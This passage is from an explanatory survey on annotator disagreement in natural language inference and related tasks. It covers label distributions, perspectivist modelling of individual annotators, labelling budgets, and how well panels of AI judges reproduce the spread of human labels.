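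On ChaosNLI, the all-human panels had an average alpha of 0.28. Disagreement (1 − alpha) was therefore 0.72, and a 10% increase would lower alpha to about 0.21. With one of eleven models on the panel, average alpha ranged from 0.23 to 0.32, and six of the models raised it above the all-human average. To pass, a model has to stay within that 10% margin in nearly all the repetitions, not just on average.

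Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 cases. The count rose to 95 with each model's best prompting method, though trying several methods also gives a model more chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough to reach a verdict. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion, although the judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* had done well on that kind of judgment.

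One image dataset had known correct answers, so Omar and colleagues could check whether accurate models pass the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

A model can pass without ever giving a minority's answer. On the 60–30–10 item, three readers agree with each other 46% of the time on average. If a model that always answers "entailment" replaces one of them, average agreement rises to 55%. For developers who want to preserve differences between annotators, Omar and colleagues suggest a stricter test that also fails a model if it raises agreement too much. They also suggest testing demographic groups separately. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed in all 13 groups.

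Passing the test means little when people barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only for an alpha of at least 0.2. The test also can't detect errors that a model shares with people. For example, a model that overlooks "said the report" would agree well with people who overlook it too.

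The same objection applies to a broader claim by Nakamura and colleagues, who see little reason in their results to prefer careful human coders to language models on quality alone. They compared 13 models with their own human labels on tasks from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, human alpha averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the human coders. On the other seven, human alpha was 0.28 and the models' alphas ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. But the same figures could arise if people and models misread the same texts. The coders also had no training or practice round, so a trained team might have set a higher standard.

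### More items or more labels per item

A developer with a budget for 3,000 labels could label 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times. Dorner and Hardt prove that labeling each item once is best for identifying the more accurate of two classifiers when there are two possible labels and the budget is large enough. A numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception for smaller budgets.

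If annotators are independently right 80% of the time, their mistakes shrink the measured gap between the two classifiers to 60% of its true size. A majority vote of three annotators is right about 90% of the time and raises the measured gap to 79% of its true size, which is 1.32 times as large. Spending the same money on labeling three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the random error in the gap by a factor of √3, or 1.73.

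The proof assumes that on every item, annotators are more likely to be right than wrong. Its conclusion can also fail if unlabelled items are expensive or if the annotators' mistakes systematically favour the worse classifier, as they do when that classifier has learned to copy the majority's errors. In that last case, more labels may only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Single labels are also a poor guide to a classifier's accuracy. A classifier that is right 90% of the time would score only 74% against labels that are right 80% of the time, if the mistakes are independent. Correcting the score requires an estimate of how often the labels are wrong, so it makes sense to collect repeated labels on at least some items.

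For training, whether it is better to relabel old examples or obtain new ones depends on how noisy the labels are. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added wrong labels to images of handwritten digits and found that relabelling became more important, relative to obtaining new examples, as the noise increased. Dorner and Hardt, however, cite evidence that when fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels, more items with single labels worked better than fewer items with several labels each.

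Developers who collect several labels per item have reason to be cautious about merging them. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) predicts that a model trained on majority labels becomes worse calibrated as the number of labels behind each vote grows, meaning that its stated probabilities move further from the real frequencies. When readers split 60–40 on items, a model trained on 65-person votes will learn to be nearly certain of the majority answer.

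The number of labels needed to predict how readers divide depends on what the developer wants to know. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a small language model on 2,179 ChaosNLI items, using between 3 and 100 labels for each. The study measured how closely the model's probabilities matched the human label distribution on new items, and how well the model's uncertainty tracked which items people disagreed about. The table shows how much of the improvement from replacing majority labels with full 100-label distributions was achieved with each number of labels.

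| Labels per item | Matching the distribution | Tracking disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few annotators give a fair estimate of the most popular label's share, which matters most for matching the distribution. Entropy also depends on the rarer labels, which small samples often miss. On the 60–30–10 item, the chance that no annotator picks the 10% label is 73% with three annotators, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty.

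Kohli kept the items fixed, so the results don't show whether 20,000 labels are better used on 2,000 items with ten labels each or on 20,000 items with one each. Ordinary data has fewer close votes than ChaosNLI, so many of the extra labels would go to items on which nearly everyone agrees.

A developer could save money by collecting extra labels only for items that are likely to divide people. Nakamura and colleagues suggest running several language models first and sending the texts on which the models disagree to human reviewers. In their data, the models disagreed about three times as much on texts that had divided the human coders as on texts that hadn't. This method would still miss any text that divides people but not models, so the developer should also collect several human labels for each text in a random sample.

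## What could replace the single correct label?

A developer who has several labels for an item still has to decide what to store as its answer. One VariErr item has the premise "yeah i can believe that" and the hypothesis "I agree with what you said." Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, list its four labels: annotators 1 and 4 chose entailment, and annotators 2 and 3 chose neutral. Both answers make sense, because people say "I can believe that" to agree with a statement, but also to say only that it wouldn't surprise them. The developer has five options:

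| Option | What the developer stores for this item |
|---|---|
| Majority label | Nothing yet, because the vote is tied and a fifth person would decide it |
| Label distribution | Entailment 0.5, neutral 0.5, contradiction 0 |
| Individual labels | Annotators 1 and 4: entailment. Annotators 2 and 3: neutral |
| Set of acceptable labels | Entailment or neutral |
| Separate readings | "Yes, I think so too": entailment. "Yes, that wouldn't surprise me": neutral |

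Keeping the individual labels is safest, because the developer can later work out the majority label, the distribution or a set of labels from them. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) urges researchers to publish the individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset. Plank argues more broadly that relying on a single label affects data, modelling and evaluation, so researchers need to rethink all three together. In 2022, most papers that introduced methods for learning from disagreement still scored their models against single labels.

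### Surveying readers or applying a rule

Whether the majority label is good enough depends on what the dataset is for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own judgment as a survey does, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply one view set out in the guidelines. When two people disagree in descriptive annotation, the developer learns something about readers, whereas in prescriptive annotation their disagreement means that one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines need work.

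Röttger and colleagues think either approach can be right, but they warn against failing to choose, which produces data that neither records the range of views nor consistently reflects one of them. SNLI and MultiNLI, with their light instructions and single correct labels, fit this description fairly well.

To show how much the choice matters, the researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Kappa was 0.20 in the group that gave its personal feelings, 0.15 in the group that got only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 in the group that got detailed guidelines, so a definition alone didn't help. Guidelines may help less with entailment, since Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators still disagreed often despite their long instructions.

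A prescriptive project can also make its disagreements easier to diagnose. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guideline they applied to each item. The developer can then see whether two annotators applied different guidelines or understood the same one differently.

### Training on the distribution

If the aim is to describe readers, the natural replacement for the majority label is the distribution of readers' labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model misrepresents reality if its output expresses certainty about an ambiguous case. On this view, the right answer for the "I can believe that" item is the even split.

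Training on soft labels needs only a small change to the usual method. A model gives each label a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. In ordinary training, the loss is the log loss, −ln q, for the one correct label. With soft labels, it is the average of the log losses for all the labels, weighted by the share of annotators who chose each one. Researchers call it cross-entropy:

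L = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ

Suppose four annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, and the model gives entailment 0.90, neutral 0.08 and contradiction 0.02. The model's cross-entropy loss against the even split is 1.32, and the lowest possible loss against that split is 0.69. If a fifth annotator had made entailment the majority label, the loss against that single label would be only 0.11.

Training adjusts each raw score in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ, the gap between the human share and the model's probability. With entailment as the single correct label, the gaps for entailment, neutral and contradiction are +0.10, −0.08 and −0.02, so the model becomes even more certain of entailment. With the soft label, they are −0.40, +0.42 and −0.02, so probability moves from entailment to neutral until the two are equally likely.

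A developer can get the same effect without changing the loss. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) draw one label at random from the distribution on each pass through the data. This item's label would be entailment about half the time and neutral the other half, so the average update is the same as with the soft label. On 10,000 images that many people had labelled, the log loss against the human labels was 0.51 with either method, compared with 0.73 for training on the majority label. When each image had only five labels, drawing single labels did slightly better than soft labels, at 0.56 against 0.59. The images showed objects and animals, so this small advantage may not carry over to entailment.

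More elaborate methods don't seem to help much. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which the best results came from two simple methods, training on soft labels and treating each annotator's label as a separate training example. It also cautions that the scores used in such comparisons measure how closely a model matches the spread of human answers, not how well it makes decisions. For example, a fact-checker that gives a claim a 50% chance of being supported still has to flag it or let it through.

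### Scores that reward vagueness

An overconfident model can also improve its score on measures of distance between distributions just by becoming less confident on every item. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) showed this with the models of the time in *Capturing Label Distribution*. They took a fixed amount of probability from each item's top label and shared it equally among all three labels. The KL divergence from the human distribution fell from 0.55 to 0.33 on ChaosNLI's SNLI items and from 0.80 to 0.35 on its MultiNLI items.

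The models had learned nothing new about which items divide people. Their accuracy stayed at 71% and 60%, because this kind of smoothing doesn't change which label ranks highest. Smoothing also gave more weight to entailment and contradiction at the same time, a combination that is rare among human annotators. Even so, the scores improved further when the predictions were spread more evenly across the labels than the human answers were.

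Zhang and colleagues then replaced 10,000 single-label training items with 1,000 ChaosNLI items that had ten labels each. The divergence fell to about 0.2 on both sets, and accuracy rose to 74% and 69%. But the new training items, like the test items, had been chosen for their close votes, and the old ones had not, so some of the gain may have come from training on items similar to the test items.

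Kohli removed this problem by training every model on the same ChaosNLI items and varying only the target. One model was trained on majority labels and another on the full distributions of human labels. Others were trained on smoothed majority labels, which give every item with the same majority the same target, such as 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Accuracy was 77% with majority labels and 78% with full distributions, a difference that could be chance. The model trained on full distributions was clearly better at recognizing which items divide people. The correlation between its uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.64, compared with 0.49 for majority labels and at most 0.49 for any amount of smoothing.

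The heaviest smoothing matched the human distribution better than soft labels did on the most contested third of the items, with a divergence of 0.14 against 0.17. On the clearest third it did much worse, at 0.27 against 0.12, because it had made the model equally uncertain about every item. For a developer deciding which verdicts to send for a second opinion, the correlation is therefore more useful than the average divergence.

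### Predicting individual annotators

A distribution doesn't show who gave which label. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, argue for perspectivism, the view that annotators' differing judgments belong in the data. The weak version collects many judgments and then merges them, so even a majority vote can count as weak perspectivism. The strong version keeps every judgment through training and testing. They argue that a majority vote can discard minority views and can be wrong when the experts are outnumbered. They accept that the strong version costs more and leaves no single answer to score a model against.

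Strong perspectivism makes it possible to model individual annotators. A typical model represents the text as a list of numbers, attaches a second list learned for a particular annotator, and predicts a label from both. For the "I can believe that" item, it should predict entailment for annotator 1 and neutral for annotator 2.

The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) shared tasks let research teams compare such methods on common data. The first, in 2021, combined language and image datasets and attracted few entries. The second focused on subjective judgments such as hate speech and misogyny. Its organisers wrote in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023) that more thought was needed on whether modelling individual annotators is useful. The 2025 edition tested such modelling directly. Its fifteen teams could predict the distribution of labels, each annotator's label, or both, on datasets of sarcasm,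 irony, paraphrase and entailment.

The three systems that ranked highest for predicting distributions all predicted each annotator's label first and then combined those predictions. The overall winner was a language model whose input included examples of each annotator's earlier labels. Those examples helped a great deal, while the annotators' demographic details made almost no difference.

On VariErr, the entailment dataset, the best system predicted individual annotators' labels with an error rate of 0.12, compared with 0.35 for always giving the most common answer. Leonardelli and colleagues report that the leading systems also used the annotators' written explanations. Their scores would mean much less if these included explanations for the test items, since a note that "the text doesn't specify" almost reveals the label. VariErr also has only four annotators, each with hundreds of labels.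 On the irony dataset, which has 506 annotators, only the winning system did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, with an error rate of 0.29 against 0.32.

Researchers in 2026 have tried to predict explanations as well as labels, but their results are hard to reconcile. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) reports a macro F1 of 94 for predicting each VariErr annotator's labels, up from 71 for an earlier model without explanations. But the test had only 50 items, and the researchers took the 71 from a previous paper instead of running both models side by side. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of a small language model for each annotator in the same dataset. These models predicted the right label only 64% of the time, while always answering "neutral" would be right about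 half the time. The gap between the two results is unexplained, so the lower figure is safer to rely on for now.

Chen and colleagues show that annotators have recognisable habits. From one label and its explanation, a classifier identified which of the four people had written them 57% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it averaged 50 of a person's annotations, it was right 96% of the time. The researchers then trained their models to prefer the target annotator's explanation over one that another person had written for the same label. This made the output easier to attribute to the right annotator, but label accuracy fell from 64% to 63%, so imitating how someone explains a label is evidently a different skill from predicting which label they will choose.

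Models of individual annotators also tend to be less accurate for people who often disagree with others, though these are the people they might be expected to help most. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, mostly of ratings for qualities such as offensiveness or politeness, and found larger errors for these annotators. Having more labels from a person had no significant benefit. Some frequent dissenters are probably careless, and no model could predict them well. But a model that falls back on the average opinion will also do badly for a careful person with unusual views.

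Another problem is readers who don't appear in the training data. Every annotator in the 2025 shared task's test data had also appeared in its training data, but most people who read a chatbot's answer will never have labelled anything.

### Acceptable sets and separate readings

A set of acceptable labels lists the answers that count as correct, without estimating who would choose each one. Plank cites earlier work suggesting that "acceptable" may be a more useful idea than "right" where there is no real ground truth. For the "I can believe that" item, entailment and neutral would both be acceptable answers from a model, and only contradiction would count as a mistake.

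Deciding which labels to include in a set of acceptable answers is difficult. In the item about Nur Jahan's father, accepting every label with at least 20% of the votes would admit all three, including entailment, which is hard to defend but got 24%. A 25% threshold would exclude entailment, but only because it happened to fall one point short. Sets also work badly when there are only two verdicts, because if "supported" and "not supported" are both acceptable, either answer is correct and the claim no longer tests anything.

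Rewriting the item goes further, because it records what each label depends on. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, want systems to check for ambiguity before they judge entailment. Their proposed system would:

1. Decide whether the premise or the hypothesis is ambiguous.
2. Identify the type of ambiguity.
3. Write a separate version of the item for each plausible reading.
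4. Label each version.

In one of their examples, "John likes Mary" seems to contradict "John doesn't know Mary". But if Mary is a celebrity whom John admires from a distance, both can be true. Rewriting the premise once for each reading would give each version a clear label, and a reader could see why the labels differ.

*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could do the rewriting. Online workers judged only 32% of GPT-4's readings correct, compared with 90% of those in a dataset of 1,645 examples prepared by linguists. That was an early result, and current models are far more capable. The paper also showed a use in fact-checking, where a model that could give an item several labels flagged political claims that were misleading because of their ambiguity.

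Rewriting can't settle every contested item, though. The people who disagreed about Sir James's nod probably read the sentence the same way, and a rewrite that said he nodded in agreement would add the fact in dispute. Jayaweera and Dorr do count Jiang and de Marneffe's largest category, uncertainty about how likely a conclusion must be, as a form of ambiguity, but for an item like the nod it is more informative to keep the distribution or ask people how probable they think the conclusion is.

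### Is entailment a matter of perspective?

Perspectivism is easiest to accept for questions such as whether a joke is funny, where two people can disagree and both be right. Entailment isn't a matter of taste. If two people read a sentence the same way, apply the same standard and still give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. The distribution of labels may then record how many people made mistakes, and a model trained on it will learn to reproduce those mistakes. A model that matched the distribution for the Nur Jahan item exactly would give 24% probability to an answer that probably came from skimming.

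Basile and colleagues reply that no judgment is fully objective, and point out that raters also disagree in medicine. One study of ovarian cancer slides found a kappa of only 0.25. This example doesn't help them much, because low agreement about a slide shows that grading is difficult but doesn't make every grade correct. A patient would also want the best pathologist's opinion over a distribution of opinions.

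Annotators often interpret the same sentence differently or apply different standards. The four people who judged "I can believe that" may all have reasoned correctly from different understandings of the phrase. Under the PASCAL definition of entailment, annotators must also decide for themselves what "most likely true" requires. People who choose different labels may therefore be answering different questions, though this doesn't make entailment a matter of taste. A majority vote also doesn't remove confusion that most annotators share.

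Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further and argue that preserving variation is valuable in itself, whether or not it improves a model, because it reflects the plurality of human values. They are mainly concerned with data in which people choose the better of two answers. The argument has force there, since people may reasonably weigh empathy against brevity in different ways. It is much weaker for entailment, because someone who misreads a sentence about a prime minister is not expressing a value that a dataset ought to protect.

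One of their suggestions does carry over. A divided court issues a single binding ruling but also publishes the dissenting opinions. A fact-checker could similarly mark a claim as supported while noting the reading on which it isn't supported.

Which side is right therefore depends on the source of the disagreement:

| Source of disagreement | Who is right | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A word or phrase has several meanings | Perspectivists | Separate readings, or a set of labels |
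| Readers require different degrees of likelihood | Perspectivists, unless the task sets a standard | The distribution |
| The guidelines don't say whether two sentences concern the same person or time | Mostly the critics, since a rule would settle it | One label, once the rule exists |
| The hypothesis adds a small detail | Depends on the use | One label for an audit, the distribution for a study of readers |
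| Some annotators know a relevant fact and others don't | The critics, if the task allows outside knowledge | The informed annotators' label |
| Someone misread the text or clicked the wrong button | The critics | The corrected label |

Jayaweera and Dorr make some of the same distinctions. They treat gaps in the guidelines as flaws in the task, and labels that people give only because two sentences look alike as probable errors. Their view differs on small added details, which they regard as a source of genuine variation regardless of the use.

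To sort items this way, a developer must know why people disagreed, and Jayaweera and Dorr report that no established method separates ambiguity in a text from annotators' habits or gaps in the guidelines. Asking annotators for a one-sentence reason with every label, as the VariErr researchers did, helps the developer work this out but makes annotation much slower.

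## Can AI judges reproduce the spread of human judgments?

Collecting a hundred labels for one sentence pair takes a hundred people's time, and ChaosNLI covers fewer than 5,000 items. AI judges are far cheaper. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 640,000 model responses for about $400. Developers already get many of their oversight signals from AI judges. If the judges' answers were split the way people's are, a developer could find contested items and estimate the split on each one without recruiting human annotators.

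*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) points out that an AI judge can agree closely with merged human labels and still miss how much the people who gave those labels disagreed.

### Three ways to get a distribution from one model

Token probabilities are the quickest way to get a spread of judgments from a language model. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. A developer can ask for the answer as a letter and read off the probabilities of A, B and C, as Riedler and colleagues did with their image models. For judges that give scores, Wang, Zhang and Choi found in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the average score, weighted by the judge's probabilities, works better than the single most likely score.

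But the probabilities show how likely the model is to give each answer, not how many readers would choose it. If 60% of readers choose entailment, a model asked for the most common answer should still put nearly all its probability on entailment. A developer who reads that probability as the share of readers will wrongly conclude that almost nobody disagrees. Training can widen this gap. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer, 2025) notes that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also makes it more confident. The added confidence is useful on clear items but harmful when readers disagree.

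Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times and counting the answers, which is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people. The result depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At temperature 1, the counts for a one-word answer approach the token probabilities. At a lower temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into about 0.99, 0.01 and 0. At temperature 0, the model should give the same answer every time. The developer therefore partly chooses the spread by setting the temperature.

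Inoshita and colleagues tested repeated sampling on 2,000 Reddit comments that people had labelled with 28 emotions. Four models labelled each comment ten times at each of four temperatures. Their average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human labels was between 0.45 and 0.59, compared with 0.30 for a small model trained on labels from the same collection. Higher temperatures brought the models' distributions somewhat closer to the human ones but did little to help identify the comments that divided people. The correlation between a model's entropy and the annotators' was 0.20 to 0.24 for the four models and 0.47 for the small one. Each comment had only three to five human labels, which limits how high these correlations could be.

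The developer can also ask the model for the shares directly, for example what percentage of annotators would call a post hateful. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with sampling in 120 settings. Stated shares were closer to the human shares in 92.5% of the settings and tracked human disagreement better in 95%. Sampling was usually better at finding the majority label.

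The comparison isn't quite fair to sampling, because Ni and colleagues asked the sampled models for the *most likely* human label. A model that correctly estimated a 60–40 split should have given the majority label all ten times, so its samples would show no disagreement. Stated shares also have a weakness, because they are the model's estimates of how a group of people would label the item and need not match how the model itself would judge it.

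### Thirty-two judges with one vote each

Another approach is to ask many different models once each, as one would ask many people. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) gave models the same NLI instructions as human annotators and treated each response as a participant. They varied the sampling settings, used models of different sizes from one family, and pooled unrelated models. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to human ones, but they disagreed in patterns of their own. Their explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues advise against directly replacing human annotators with models on tasks like NLI.

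Li and colleagues asked how many randomly chosen people would recover ChaosNLI's 100-person label distribution as well as a panel of AI models does. They had 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, label 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tasks, giving one-word answers at temperature 0. A third of the items had low entropy in the human labels, a third medium and a third high.

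For an item with human shares hᵢ and panel shares qᵢ, the panel's squared error is Σ(qᵢ − hᵢ)². One random person's answer has an expected squared error of 1 − Σhᵢ², and averaging m people divides that by m. The panel's equivalent size is therefore:

equivalent size = average expected squared error of one person / average squared error of the panel

On an item that splits 60–30–10, one person's expected error is 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54. If all 32 judges choose entailment, the panel's error is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26, so the panel is as accurate as 0.54/0.26 = 2.1 people, and would be no more accurate with a thousand judges who all chose entailment.

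| Task | Error of one person | Error of 32 judges | Equivalent people | Limit with more judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI items | 0.454 | 0.197 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| SNLI items | 0.340 | 0.0907 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Story explanations | 0.166 | 0.0483 | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The last column extends the curve to an unlimited number of judges, assuming that the added judges resemble the existing ones and that their errors overlap just as much. Doubling the panel from 32 to 64 judges would add at most about a tenth of a person.

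Li and colleagues also tested a partly different panel of 32 models on 1,000 online comments, each of which at least 50 people had rated as toxic or not. The panel was equivalent to 1.5 people. The comments came in equal numbers from five bands of toxicity ratings, so they were probably more contested than a random sample. Still, the result suggests that the problem isn't limited to entailment.

The main limitation is that nobody asked the judges to estimate the distribution of human answers. If all 32 models had correctly estimated that an item splits 60–30–10, and each had named the most common answer, the panel would still have scored 2.1. The study therefore measures how the models' single answers divide, not how well each model could predict the human split. This is the method a developer uses when polling a panel and reading the vote as a human split. Asking each model to estimate the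 shares might work better, and would be cheap to test with the same 32 models and items.

### Shared errors

Averaging works well for people because one person's departure from the group tends to cancel another's. On the 60–30–10 item, a vote for neutral offsets a vote for entailment. But if two judges both say entailment, they miss in the same direction, and averaging them changes nothing. For a panel of m judges drawn from the 32, the expected error is:

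panel error = c + (v − c)/m

Here v is the average squared error of a single judge, and c measures how far two judges' errors overlap. For independent people c is zero, so the error keeps shrinking as more people are added. On the MultiNLI items, the published figures imply that v is about 0.43 and c about 0.19. One judge is therefore worth about one person and eight are worth about two, while going from eight to 32 adds only about a quarter of a person.

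Adding a few points to neutral on every item wouldn't correct most of the panel's error. Li and colleagues found that constant biases, such as choosing neutral too rarely, made up only 11% of the error on MultiNLI, 5% on SNLI and 0.1% on the story task. The rest varied from item to item. Listing the answer options in a different order changed some labels, but the new labels still overlapped with the other judges' labels more than they would have if the changes had been independent.

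*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports the same pattern using a simpler measure. It counts each answer as right or wrong against the majority of 100 people. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' mistakes, k judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. For nine judges from seven companies, φ was 0.39 on MultiNLI items, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, no better than its best member. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

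Human panels would show some of this overlap too, because many people depart from the majority on the same contested items. By the same measure, simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. The AI judges' 2.2 is low, but it should be compared with about five rather than ten.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect, because their judgments are still correlated. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) first tried to get variety from single models by having them imitate experts' writing and dissertations. This hardly changed the answers, while models from different companies varied much more. In the nine-judge study, however, the average correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining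 the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Newer models also tend to disagree with people on the same items, though this evidence comes from a different task. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested three low-cost judges from different companies (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) on 4,000 comparisons in which a chatbot user had picked the better of two answers. When all three judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the user 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent.

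That gap doesn't prove that the judges share a bias, as Han and Kim acknowledge. Each comparison had one human vote, and if that user had unusual taste, three good judges would all disagree with the vote. They also cite an analysis of twelve judges in which the user agreed with a unanimous panel only 60.6% of the time. If people typically split about 60–40 on such comparisons, even a panel that always picked the option most people preferred would agree with the user only about 60% of the time.

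### Choosing the members

Because the judges overlap, the most accurate models don't necessarily make the best panel. On the MultiNLI items, the five most accurate of Li and colleagues' judges included three versions of Kimi. The researchers replaced one of these and a Qwen model with a GPT-5.6 model and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 18th and 24th for accuracy. The panel's accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, and its equivalent size rose from 2.1 to 2.5 people. That is larger than the equivalent size of all 32 judges together, and above the limit of 2.4, which applies only to adding similar judges without selecting them.

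They repeated this for panels of five and seven on all four datasets, swapping at most two members each time. Accuracy always rose, by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and equivalent size rose by 11% to 33%. The gains may be smaller in practice because the researchers chose and tested each panel on the same items. The method reduces the need for human labels, but a developer would still need human label distributions for some items to know which judges to swap.

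### Reasoning and training

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards correct answers in areas such as mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning from human feedback instead rewards answers that people prefer. Rewarding a model for one correct answer might make it worse at predicting when people will give different answers.

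Ni and colleagues tested this with pairs of models built from the same base by the two methods, in five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters. Their five datasets covered hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and three kinds of emotion. Each model predicted the share of annotators who would give a text a particular label, sometimes after seeing five worked examples. On texts where at least a third of annotators had rejected the majority label, the models trained with verifiable rewards were closer to the human share than their counterparts in 9 of 50 comparisons.

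The difference is smaller on average. The table gives the typical gap between the predicted and actual shares on these contested texts, averaged over model sizes and datasets.

| Model | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, direct answer | 26 points | 24 points |
| Human feedback, step-by-step reasoning | 21 points | 24 points |
| Verifiable rewards, long reasoning | 25 points | 26 points |

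Without examples, models trained on human feedback that reasoned before answering had the clearest advantage, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. None of the methods did well. Answering "50%" every time would have missed by at most 17 points, because Ni and colleagues had selected texts with nearly even splits. The models weren't told this, and always answering 50% would do badly on ordinary texts. But on a random sample, the models trained with verifiable rewards were closer to the human share in 62% of comparisons, though no better at identifying which texts divided people.

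To look for a cause, the researchers read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's two largest models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning from the model trained with verifiable rewards focused on the annotation guidelines and relied on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while the other model's reasoning covered how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve the predictions.

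The explanation is reasonable, but the design can't isolate the effect of the rewards, because only the largest reasoning model was trained with them directly. DeepSeek made the four smaller ones by training existing models to imitate the largest one's reasoning. All five models date from early 2025, and none of the datasets tests entailment.

Two studies from 2026 also suggest that reasoning helps a model choose a single label more than it helps the model predict how people's judgments divide. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated the influence of the reasoning text from the model's existing tendencies. As the reasoning went on, it increasingly determined the top label, but the shape of the rest of the distribution came mostly from those existing tendencies. In the nine-judge study, step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation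 between judges' mistakes on MultiNLI from 0.39 to 0.46, and the panel's accuracy fell from 72% to 69%.

Using a larger model doesn't reliably help either. Ruiz and colleagues compared models on 300 TikTok posts connected with a German state election. Annotators often disagreed about whether a post was intolerant, and on this question the largest Gemma 3 model had a squared error of 0.31, compared with 0.17 for the middle-sized one. However, the largest Qwen model usually did best in its family. Ni and colleagues found that increasing model size improved predictions of the majority label more consistently than predictions of how annotators split on contested texts.

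### Starting from a few human labels

AI judges get closer to human distributions when they have some human data. In Ni and colleagues' tests, small models trained on thousands of human annotations beat the best prompted language models on most of the datasets. For NLI, *Seeing the Big through the Small* reports that a few experts' explanations of their labels significantly improved language models' estimates of the human distribution. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024) found that model-written explanations work about as well if people supply the labels. That would save annotators much of their time, since writing explanations is the slow part of the work.

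Developers can also change the judge itself. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) proposes training judges to minimise the KL divergence between their distribution and the human one. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that a reliable judge has to model the preferences of a defined population, because training on single labels forces one answer onto questions that have several. *Human-Residual Steering* adjusts the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its weights. All these methods need human distributions to learn from, and a judge fitted to one group of annotators may not predict another group's judgments.

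A developer who has no distributions of human judgments can still send people the items that models disagree about, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* compared three models on 825 utterances that experts had labelled, and accuracy fell as the models disagreed more. On the nine-judge study's MultiNLI items, the panel was right 91% of the time when it was unanimous and 63% when it wasn't. But the panel's entropy correlated with human entropy at only 0.30, so this method would probably miss many items that divide people.

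## Should a reward model learn the majority label or the distribution?

When people or AI judges disagree about a claim, a developer still has to decide how much to reward a model for making it. If the reward for a kind of claim is too high, the language model will learn to make more claims of that kind.

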